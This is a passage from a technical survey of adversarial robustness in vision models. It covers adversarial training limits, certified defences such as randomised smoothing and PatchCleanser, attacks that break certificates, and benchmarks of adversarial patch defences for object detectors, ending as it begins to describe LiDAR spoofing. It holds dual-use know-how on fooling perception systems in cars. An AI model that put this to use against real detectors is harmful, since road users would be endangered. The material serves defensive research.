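where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow, but *E* stays. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Coming close to that limit, which is also roughly where they put human performance, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind their best model.

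An extrapolation that long could be far off, and it assumes that the training method stays the same. In the same study, changes to the method allowed a network less than a third the size of the previous best model to reach 71.59% with the same computing budget, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. The estimate is therefore better evidence against scaling up the current method than against adversarial training in general.

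Some of the remaining error comes from invalid test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong. They judged an image valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the perturbation had produced something that looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the limit predicted by the formula.

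The remaining 1,902 images were still recognisable, so about 72% of the model's failures were real errors. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score only from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the human average rises to 96.46%. The human figures aren't worst-case figures like the model's, because they come from three people who worked on the study and the perturbations weren't designed to fool them. The gap is still large, even though the model had trained on this perturbation set.

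### Larger and smaller changes of the same kind

The smallest departure from the training conditions is a different limit in the same norm. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained CIFAR-10 models at several L∞ limits and tested each model at all of them. These are some of their accuracy figures for a ResNet-18, a fairly small network:

| L∞ limit in training | Clean images | Attack at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
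|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Hou and Liu seem too harsh in concluding that robustness learned at one perturbation limit carries over poorly to others. Training at 1/255 raised accuracy against attacks at 4/255 from almost zero to 51%, and a model trained at 8/255 did as well against those attacks as one trained at 4/255. The main drawback of training against large perturbations is that accuracy on clean images drops, by 11 percentage points between the first row of the table and the last.

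To reduce that drawback, Hou and Liu built a network that takes the expected attack size as an extra input and uses it to rescale its internal features. It scored 93.9% on clean images, nearly as high as the undefended model, and 45.2% at 8/255, higher than the specialised model. In deployment the attack size is unknown, so someone would have to choose the setting in advance, though Hou and Liu report that robustness carries over when the setting is wrong. Their default test was 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack would probably lower the scores under attack.

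### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Attacks that use a different norm are a bigger problem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some kinds of data, robustness to one perturbation set rules out robustness to another. Their example has two equally common labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each input has one strong feature, *x*₀, which equals *y* with a high probability *p*₀ and −*y* otherwise. It also has *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean *yη* and variance 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but many together predict it well.

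Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with *η* = 0.02, and *p*₀ is 95%. For an input labelled +1, the weak features add up to about 200, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

An L∞ attacker may change every feature by 2*η*, or 0.04. This change is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1. But subtracting 0.04 from each of the 10,000 weak features moves their sum from about 200 to about −200, and the sum classifier's accuracy drops to 2.3%.

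An L1 attacker can change the features by a total of 2. If the attacker changes only the weak features, their sum moves by at most 2, and the classifier that uses this sum is 97.6% accurate. But the same total change is enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so the attacker can make the classifier that relies on that feature wrong every time.

A cleverer combination of features doesn't help. After the L∞ attack, an input labelled +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input labelled −1 looks exactly the same after the L1 attack has flipped its strong feature. The classifier has to give both the same treatment, although their correct labels differ. Let *p*₊₋ be the probability that it answers +1 for inputs like these, and *p*₋₊ the probability that it answers +1 in the opposite case, where the strong feature is negative and the weak ones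 are positive. Its accuracy under the two attacks is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})$$

The two figures always add up to 100%, so every classifier averages 50% across the two attacks, the same as one that ignores the input and always answers +1. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

A similar result has been proved for L∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. If the features form a grid, a shift can move the strong feature to a place where the classifier expects a weak one. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring every position the strong feature might reach, but it then depends on the weak features, which L∞ noise can reverse. With *N* possible positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Shifts of up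 to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

These proofs apply to an artificial distribution, and Tramèr and Boneh do not present them as evidence that the conflict is inevitable for real images. But they suspect that image classifiers rely on superficial statistical patterns that behave similarly.

### The same conflict in images

To see how far the conflict extends to images, Tramèr and Boneh trained separate MNIST models against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, L1 changes of up to 10 and L2 changes of up to 2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They also trained one model against all three. The table gives each model's accuracy under the strongest of several attacks. In the last column, the attacker can choose the norm that works best on each image.

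| Trained against | L∞ attack | L1 attack | L2 attack | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training against L∞ attacks gave almost no protection against L1 or L2 attacks. Training against either L1 or L2 attacks protected fairly well against the other, but not against L∞. A developer who tested the L∞-trained model only on L∞ attacks would see 91.1% accuracy and have no warning that another attack could reduce it to 11%.

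Gradient-based attacks also overstated the L∞ model's robustness. Almost every MNIST pixel is black or white, and the network had learned to respond strongly to a pixel only once its value passed about 0.3, the perturbation limit used in training. An L1 attacker can raise a black pixel past that threshold, which an L∞ attacker cannot do, but below the threshold the strong response has no gradient to indicate which pixels are worth changing. The gradient-based L1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh designed therefore left accuracy at 66.9%, while an attack that used no gradients reduced it to 15.0%. Adversarial training can thus itself produce obfuscated gradients, particularly for types of perturbation not used in training.

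On CIFAR-10, more of the protection carried over. The attacks had limits of 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1, and an undefended model scored zero against both. A model trained against L∞ attacks scored 71.0% against L∞ attacks and 16.4% against L1 attacks. A model trained against L1 attacks scored 66.2% against L1 attacks and 53.4% against L∞ attacks. A developer who could train against only one of the two would do much better to choose L1, although this might not hold at other limits or on other data.

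Training on L∞ noise helped less against rotations and shifts. Under the worst small rotation and shift, the model trained on L∞ noise was only about 9% accurate, compared with 5.9% for the undefended model. The model trained on rotations and shifts scored about 83% against them but zero against L∞ noise.

### Training on several sets at once

A developer who knows which types of perturbation to expect can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this. Both compute a perturbation of every type for each image. The first trains only on the most damaging one, while the second trains on all of them and averages the loss. With either method, computing time grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types.

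Both methods worked better than training on a single set of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the model trained on the most damaging perturbation scored 61.1% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1, compared with 53.1% for the best single-norm model. If the two sets had not conflicted, the score could have been as high as 66.2%, about 5 percentage points more. Against an attacker who could choose between L∞ noise and rotations, the same method scored 65.7%, while the models trained on just one of these scored 8.7% and zero.

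The results on MNIST were less encouraging. The 52.4% in the table is a large improvement on 6.8%, but models trained separately for each norm reached at least 71.8% on their own norm. The combined model had again learned to use thresholds, which kept the gradient attacks used in training from finding L1 and L2 perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that don't use gradients, though this would take a lot of computation.

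Combining the outputs of several specialised models is not a simple solution either. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. For example, if the system averages their outputs, a large error in one model's output can outweigh the other's correct output.

An attacker can also mix perturbation types that the developer trained on separately, such as a small rotation with faint noise. Tramèr and Boneh limited the mixture so that using half the allowed rotation left only half the allowed noise. Against models trained on both types, mixing lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise made less difference, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this pattern from their analysis of linear classifiers, where mixing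 two types of noise is no stronger than using the better type alone, but mixing noise with rotation can be stronger than using either alone.

### Perturbations nobody trained on

Developers cannot list every perturbation in advance, so some researchers test models on types left out of training. Kang and colleagues did this in 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. According to Tramèr and Boneh's summary, models trained against attacks bounded by one norm (L∞, L1 or L2) were not robust to attacks bounded by the others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a later study by Kang and colleagues, added attacks outside the usual norms, including simulated fog and snow placed to cause errors, and found that existing defences gave little protection against these attacks.

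More recent models do better in some settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports tests of 40 pretrained networks on six small image datasets, including photographs of aircraft, flowers and pets. The researchers adapted each network with adversarial training at an L∞ limit of 4/255, using two loss functions and three training procedures. They measured accuracy on clean images, under L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, and under common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression.

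The published tables give each configuration a score that sums its accuracies over the five conditions and six collections, so a perfect score would be 30. The best configuration, a large convolutional network trained with TRADES, scored 19.79, an average accuracy of 66%. The median configuration trained with the same procedure scored about 10.9, or 36%. These averages include clean images and the L∞ attack used in training, so accuracy on the unfamiliar attacks may be lower. On two of the collections, general object photographs and satellite images of land use, the best configurations exceeded 80% in every condition.

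Part of this success probably comes from overlap between the perturbation sets. The networks took images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and the L2 limit was 2. An attacker who spread that change evenly could shift each value by only 1.3/255, well within the L∞ limit of 4/255 used in training. L2 attacks exceed the L∞ limit only when they concentrate the change on fewer pixels. Accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy under common corruptions better than it predicted accuracy under L1 attacks, so good performance in bad weather is weak evidence of resistance to a few strongly altered pixels.

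Network design also has some effect. Singh, Croce and Hein applied L∞ adversarial training to modern networks on ImageNet. They found that replacing the first layer, which divides the image into patches, with a stack of small convolutional filters improved robustness to L1 and L2 attacks that were not used in training.

Averages across attacks can hide failures on the worst one. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that covers 16 models and nine attack types at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker can steer a model away from the correct label. The result also depends on the maximum attack strength the benchmark allows.

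Physical attacks are a more direct test for perception systems. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested three: patterned spectacle frames that fool face recognition, stickers on a stop sign, and adversarial patches. Standard adversarial training against small pixel changes gave very limited protection. All three attacks fall well outside the range of changes those models were trained on.

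Wu and colleagues then kept the min-max method but changed the perturbation set. Their new training attack places a small rectangle somewhere in the image and can fill it with any pattern. Models trained this way were highly robust to all three physical attacks, including the one that used spectacle frames, which are not rectangular. Training on perturbations that resemble the real attack can therefore protect against variants the developer did not train on, at least when those attacks were designed before the defence.

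## Can a proof of robustness settle the matter?

A certificate gives a lower limit on a model's robustness, whereas attacks give only an upper one. It is a proof, for one input *x* and one perturbation set *S*, that the model's output stays the same under every change in the set:

$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for all }\delta\in S$$

The proof covers every change in *S*, so it holds however an attacker searches. For example, the toy classifier from earlier outputs "stop sign" below 0.55. If the input is 0.50, no change smaller than 0.05 can alter the answer, so no future attack limited to such changes can succeed. Hidden gradients don't matter either, because the proof doesn't rely on a failed search.

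Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model is proven to label correctly under every perturbation in the set. No attack within that set can reduce accuracy below this figure.

Proofs about large networks are hard to obtain. Exact methods either find a harmful change or prove that none exists, but in 2019 they worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Faster methods, such as interval bound propagation, calculate how far a perturbation could move the values in each layer. They overestimate the movement, so they can fail to certify a robust image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that none of these methods had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

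### Adding noise and counting the answers

Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network at all. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. An ordinary classifier *f* labels each copy, and the system outputs the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

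If that label wins a share *p* of the copies, and *p* is more than half, the output cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its inverse turns a share into a number of standard deviations.

The proof works because a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes the winning label can lose. Among all classifiers that give the original image a share of *p*, the worst case has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. The share then falls to

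$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

and the label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 99% of the copies are classified as "stop sign". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, *R* is 1.16. A perturbation of size 1.0 leaves "stop sign" with at least 63% of the votes, and one of size 1.16 could bring it down to 50%.

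This radius is small for a full-sized picture. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and an L2 change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them moves each by only 0.76/255, less than one brightness step. Changing every value by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 12. Certifying that with the same 99% share would require a σ of about 5.2, which is noise five times as large as the whole range from black to white. The guarantee covers larger changes to fewer values, such as 8/255 on about 1,370 of them, but not turning one black pixel white, which has an L2 size of 1.73.

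Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower bound, accepting a 0.1% chance that a radius was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The number of copies also limits the radius: even if all 100,000 agree, the method can certify only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate, as their ImageNet results show:

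| Certified L2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

A working system can skip the certificate and only predict. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the vote was too close on 12% of ordinary images, so the system abstained. An attacker can make the system abstain much more often by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius to bring the winning share close to one half. The system would then usually give no answer instead of a wrong one, which is still a problem for a car approaching a stop sign.

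Newer versions clean up the noisy copies before classifying them, usually with a diffusion model. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) both do this, the second with a pretrained classifier that scores 88.6% on clean ImageNet images. These systems closely resemble the diffusion purifiers that lost most of their reported robustness to better attacks, but their guarantee still holds because it depends only on the vote count. The proof assumes nothing about *f*, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as *f*.

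Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that a one-step denoiser misestimates the noise, so the cleaned image differs more from the original as σ grows. They trained the classifier on the noise that caused the most harmful errors and reported record certified L2 accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Denoising takes more computation, since every noisy copy must pass through a second large network. It can raise the share of images certified at a given radius, but it can't extend the guarantee to larger changes without a higher vote share. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation larger than *R*, some classifier with the same vote share would change its prediction.

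### Masking an adversarial patch

An L2 limit is a poor model of a sticker, which can change hundreds of pixels completely. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) obtained certificates against adversarial patches anywhere in the image by masking parts of the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

The defender first chooses the largest patch to defend against, for example a 32-by-32-pixel square on a 224-by-224 image, which is about 2% of the image's area. PatchCleanser then uses 36 overlapping masks, each 64 by 64 pixels, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

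Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign as "speed limit". In the first round, the system applies each of 36 masks separately and classifies each masked image. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label. Here they disagree, because the classifier outputs "stop sign" when a mask hides the sticker but still outputs "speed limit" for many of the other masks.

The second round tests each minority answer. The system keeps the mask that produced the answer and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If the first mask hid the sticker, every second mask leaves a clean picture with parts missing, so all the answers should be "stop sign". The system accepts a unanimous answer. If the first mask missed the sticker, one of the second masks will hide it and bring back "stop sign", so a wrong label can't be unanimous and the system discards it. If no minority answer passes, the system outputs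 the majority label from the first round.

The proof only requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. When it does, the correct label always appears in the first round and passes the second. Xiang and colleagues could check this condition without designing any attacks, by running the classifier on each labelled test image under all 666 distinct combinations of one or two masks.

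With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model. Its certified accuracy against one 2% square was 62.1%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for single labels. The certified share depends heavily on what the attacker may add:

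| Permitted on a 224-by-224 ImageNet image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square covering 2% of the image | 62.1% |
| One square of 64 by 64 pixels (8%) | 46.1% |
| One square of 112 by 112 pixels (25%) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

Xiang and colleagues measured the last two figures on only 500 images. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% in every case.

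The defender therefore has to guess the size, shape and number of patches beforehand. A high guess somewhat lowers the share of images that can be certified, but the guarantee doesn't cover patches that exceed the guess. A 2% limit may be too low for road signs. Sign classifiers often receive a picture cropped closely around the sign, so a sticker on a tenth of the sign's face would cover nearly a tenth of the image. Certification may be easier for sign classifiers in another respect, because they have far fewer labels than ImageNet's 1,000. On a ten-label subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy against a 2% square was 96.4%.

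Running time is another obstacle. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels 9 metres in that time. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest using several processors in parallel or checking only some video frames.

PatchCleanser also protects only classifiers, but a car needs a detector to find the sign. Two related defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, certify detectors against patches that make an object disappear. DetectorGuard raises an alarm when a robust classifier finds evidence of an object that the detector has missed. ObjectSeeker runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image and merges the results.

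### A valid certificate for the wrong label

A certificate guarantees that the output is stable, but not that it is correct. The developer can check both on a labelled test image, but on the road the system receives an image that someone may already have altered, and it can only certify the region around that image.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this with the Shadow Attack. Instead of looking for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, the attack makes a large change that ends up well inside the region of a wrong label. It chooses a wrong label ȳ and a perturbation δ to solve

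$$\max_{\bar y\neq y,\ \delta}\ -L(x+\delta,\bar y)-\lambda_c\,C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)-\lambda_s\,D(\delta)$$

The loss *L*, averaged over many noisy copies, is small when the copies receive the wrong label. The other three terms make the change hard to notice by penalising shifts in overall colour, rough texture, and differences between the red, green and blue channels. The resulting change mostly lightens and darkens the image smoothly, so it can have a large L2 size and still look natural.

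The attack made smoothed classifiers mislabel every validation image on which they did not abstain. A stricter version that allowed only grey changes succeeded on 98.5%. In one case, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate with a large radius.

The certificates were valid. Each one guaranteed that every image within its radius had the same label, but the original picture was outside that radius.

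Rejecting images with small radii would not reliably stop the attack. On CIFAR-10, with the noise level σ at 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones. The attack was less successful on ImageNet, where attacked images averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61 at the same noise level, but Ghiasi and colleagues tried only 10 of the 999 possible wrong labels.

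Certificates can even help an attacker, because the certified radius shows which changes are too small to be worth trying. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

### A proof about detection

If a certified label can be wrong, a proof that the system will notice tampering would be more useful. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) offer such a proof in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Their detector compares the features that the classifier computes from an image with a second version of the image, in which each pixel value is rounded to a prime number. A value of 0.38, for example, becomes 38, which is then rounded to either 37 or 41, depending on a secret bit for that pixel.

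The detector finds the reference images most similar to each version and measures how differently the two groups of neighbours are arranged. A perturbation that fools the classifier should change the features far more than it changes the rounded pixels, which would make the two arrangements differ in an unusual way.

The central theorem states that, with high probability, this measure differs between a clean image and its perturbed version by at least

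$$\tau=\max\{L_{\mathrm{adv}}-U_{\mathrm{clean}},\ L_{\mathrm{clean}}-U_{\mathrm{adv}},\ 0\}$$

where *L* and *U* are lower and upper bounds on the measure for perturbed and clean images. If the two ranges overlap, τ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. If τ is positive, a simple threshold can separate the two kinds of image, provided the system estimates the measure to within τ/3.

The proof covers only a limited attacker, who changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount, does not know the secret bits, and uses a perturbation that leaves τ above zero. The last condition is the weak point, because a capable attacker would look for perturbations that violate it. Kaul and colleagues argue that τ grows with the size of the perturbation, but the assumption they cite only puts an upper limit on how far the features move on average. It sets no minimum, and an attacker trying to avoid detection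 would want to move them as little as possible.

The proof also applies to a threshold on one measure, while the detector in the experiments feeds six measures into a trained classifier. That detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 standard attacks. Its accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% when Kaul and colleagues attacked it knowing everything except the secret bits, and averaged over guesses at those bits. These are good results for a detector under adaptive attack, but later attackers have often overturned experimental results of this kind. The bits are also fixed once the system is in use. If someone extracted them from a purchased car, the threat model would not cover that attacker until the maker replaced the bits.

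### How long a certificate lasts

A sound certificate rules out one of the three ways a defence can fail after deployment. As long as the model stays the same, nobody will find a better attack within the certified set on the images the certificate covers.

Models in use change, and a certificate for one set of parameters does not carry over to the next. The same method can certify the new model, but it can be slow. At 110 seconds each, certifying the 500 ImageNet photographs that Cohen and colleagues used would take 15 hours on one processor, and the full validation set of 50,000 would take about two months. The certified accuracy is also only an estimate for scenes that differ from the test images.

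Perturbations outside the set remain possible, so the value of a certificate depends on how well the set matches what attackers can do. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers few of the changes that could happen to a road sign. A limit on sticker size is more realistic, since larger stickers are easier for people to notice and remove. This limit is also easier to revise. If attackers start using larger stickers, a developer can enlarge PatchCleanser's masks, keep the same classifier, and calculate in advance how many test images would lose their certificates.

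## How have defences against physical attacks held up?

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers any adversarial patch up to a stated size, but most patch defences have no guarantee. They try to find the patch, remove it from the picture and run an ordinary detector on the rest. Defences against false sensor signals similarly look for something that separates a fake reading from a real one. Each of these defences relies on an assumption about what attackers will or can do. In one well-documented case, a new attack broke a defence's assumption within about a year.

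### Finding and removing an adversarial patch

Designers used to test their patch defences on different attacks, patch sizes and detectors, which made the results hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tests on 11 defences. The researchers used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, then pasted them into photographs from two standard collections to make 94,000 images. In the main tests, the patch hid a person from the detector. The attacker knew everything about the detector but ignored the defence.

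The benchmark scores detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the people and adds fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. The table gives each defence's average score over all attacks and detectors, and its lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean | Worst case |
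|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Regions unlike clean images, using a generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Regions that don't fit the scene, using a segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Patches, using a trained detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Patch pixels, using a trained segmentation network | 60.9 | 20.6 |
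| Jedi | Areas with a lot of unpredictable detail | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Regions unlike clean images, using a diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

All nine defences helped a lot on average. Their worst results differ much more than their averages. NutNet and PAD, for example, are less than half a point apart on average but 15 points apart at their lowest. Much of the variation depends on which detector the defence protects. With YOLOv3, NAPGuard never fell below 82.6. Eight of the nine had their worst result with DDETR, a transformer-based detector that averaged only 4.6 without any defence. A car maker should therefore test a patch defence on the exact detector it will ship.

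Some of the nine defences are too slow to use in driving. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels 400 metres in that time. NutNet is among the fastest.

A defence's accuracy in locating patches poorly predicted how well it stopped attacks. NAPGuard outlined patches by far the most accurately, but NutNet, whose outlines were only average, let the fewest attacks succeed. Some designers had reported only how well their defence found patches. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring how well the detector finds people after the defence has been applied.

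The physical test used 540 images of 30 patches, taken at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from a range of angles. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision rose from about 60 at 3 metres to about 85 at 9 metres. The defences also did better in brighter light. Average precision was 30 to 50% lower when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera than at other angles.

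Defences that had done well on digital images mostly did well here too, but PAD fell behind many of the others. It still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too. A defence that deletes part of the scene can cause the same error as the attack, so how often it deletes real objects matters as much as how often it catches patches.

### When the attacker designs the patch around the defence

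The scores in the table come from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which got past several of the defences and bypassed SAC easily. LGS relies on patches having abrupt pixel changes, so an attacker can get around it by also optimising the patch for smoothness. The attacker loses little by doing this, because only some kinds of patch need abrupt changes to work.

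PAD was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues think this is because PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large network that divides a picture into objects, and the network's complexity makes it hard to improve a patch by following gradients. They also think DIFFender is harder to attack than NutNet because its diffusion model involves randomness.

Both explanations resemble obfuscated gradients, which made many image-classifier defences look stronger than they were. PAD may be robust, but the difficulty of optimising through it is weak evidence of that.

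Zmask and Jedi resisted adaptive attacks for a better reason, which is that they detect features many kinds of patch need in order to work. Zmask detects strong activity inside the network, and Jedi detects dense, unpredictable detail in the image. Patches that avoided these features also lost much of their effect on the detector. But neither defence was strong to begin with, and their worst-case scores were 6.4 and 19.0. The two certified defences in the benchmark rule out successful adaptive attacks within stated limits, though they scored about 69 in a test where NutNet scored 87.

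An attack that doesn't use gradients would be a harder test for PAD. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) describe one that needs only the detector's confidence scores. It tries small changes to the patch, keeps those that lower the score for the original object, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. They counted an attack as successful when that score fell by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below.

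| Detector | Success rate | Median share of image covered | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |

The figures show that an attacker can attack a detector without gradients, but not that PAD would fail, because these detectors had no defence and each patch was tailored to one image. At 30 seconds per image, 1,079 queries to a system protected by PAD would take about nine hours, which wouldn't stop a patient attacker.

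### Patches that look natural

Most early patches look like brightly coloured noise. Newer methods use generative models to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon. Zheng and colleagues found that these natural-looking patches got past most of the defences. The table shows average precision with three of the defences, under three noisy patches and two natural-looking ones.

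| Attack | Appearance | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | Noisy | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | Noisy | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA | Noisy | 44.4 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| DM-NAP | Natural | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 |
| GNAP | Natural | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 |

SAC gave practically no protection against the natural-looking patches. The area it marked for removal had less than 2% overlap with the actual patch, compared with more than 20% for the noisy ones.

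But the natural-looking patches were also much weaker attacks. Even with no defence, they left average precision above 70, and an attacker facing SAC would still do better with a noisy patch. Only the stronger defences remove most of the noisy patches' advantage. With NAPGuard, average precision is between 68 and 81 under all five attacks, so an attacker could choose a natural-looking patch with little loss of effectiveness.

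Researchers had generally explained the problem by arguing that noisy patches contain far more fine, high-frequency detail than their surroundings, while natural-looking patches blend in. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies and found little difference between the two kinds. On a standard measure of how far apart two sets of images are, the noisy patches were all close to one another and the natural-looking ones were further away. The defences had in effect learned what one family of patches looks like, so they missed patches from outside it.

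If that is right, training on a wider variety of patches should help, and it did. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60% of their images. Average precision rose by 15 points on average, and for NAPGuard against DM-NAP it went from 71.4 to 85.7. They also tested two older attacks that they had left out of the training images:

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | After | AdvTshirt, before | After |
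|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 | 71.3 | 34.3 | 64.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 70.9 |
| Adyolo | 18.3 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 37.5 |

SAC and NAPGuard improved greatly against patches left out of their training, so training on varied patches teaches a defence something more general than a list of known patterns. Adyolo gained almost as much as SAC against AdvTshirt but very little against AdvCloak, and it stayed weak against both. Both omitted attacks date from 2020 and were designed to beat detectors, not these retrained defences. The results are therefore good evidence about unfamiliar patches but little evidence about an attacker who studies the retrained SAC and looks for what it still misses.

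### A car made of false laser returns

LiDAR spoofing adds false points to a sensor's point cloud without changing how anything looks. The sensor times the echo of each laser pulse and computes the distance as *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the delay. An attacker can use another laser to send back a false echo, which the sensor records as a point at whatever distance the delay implies.

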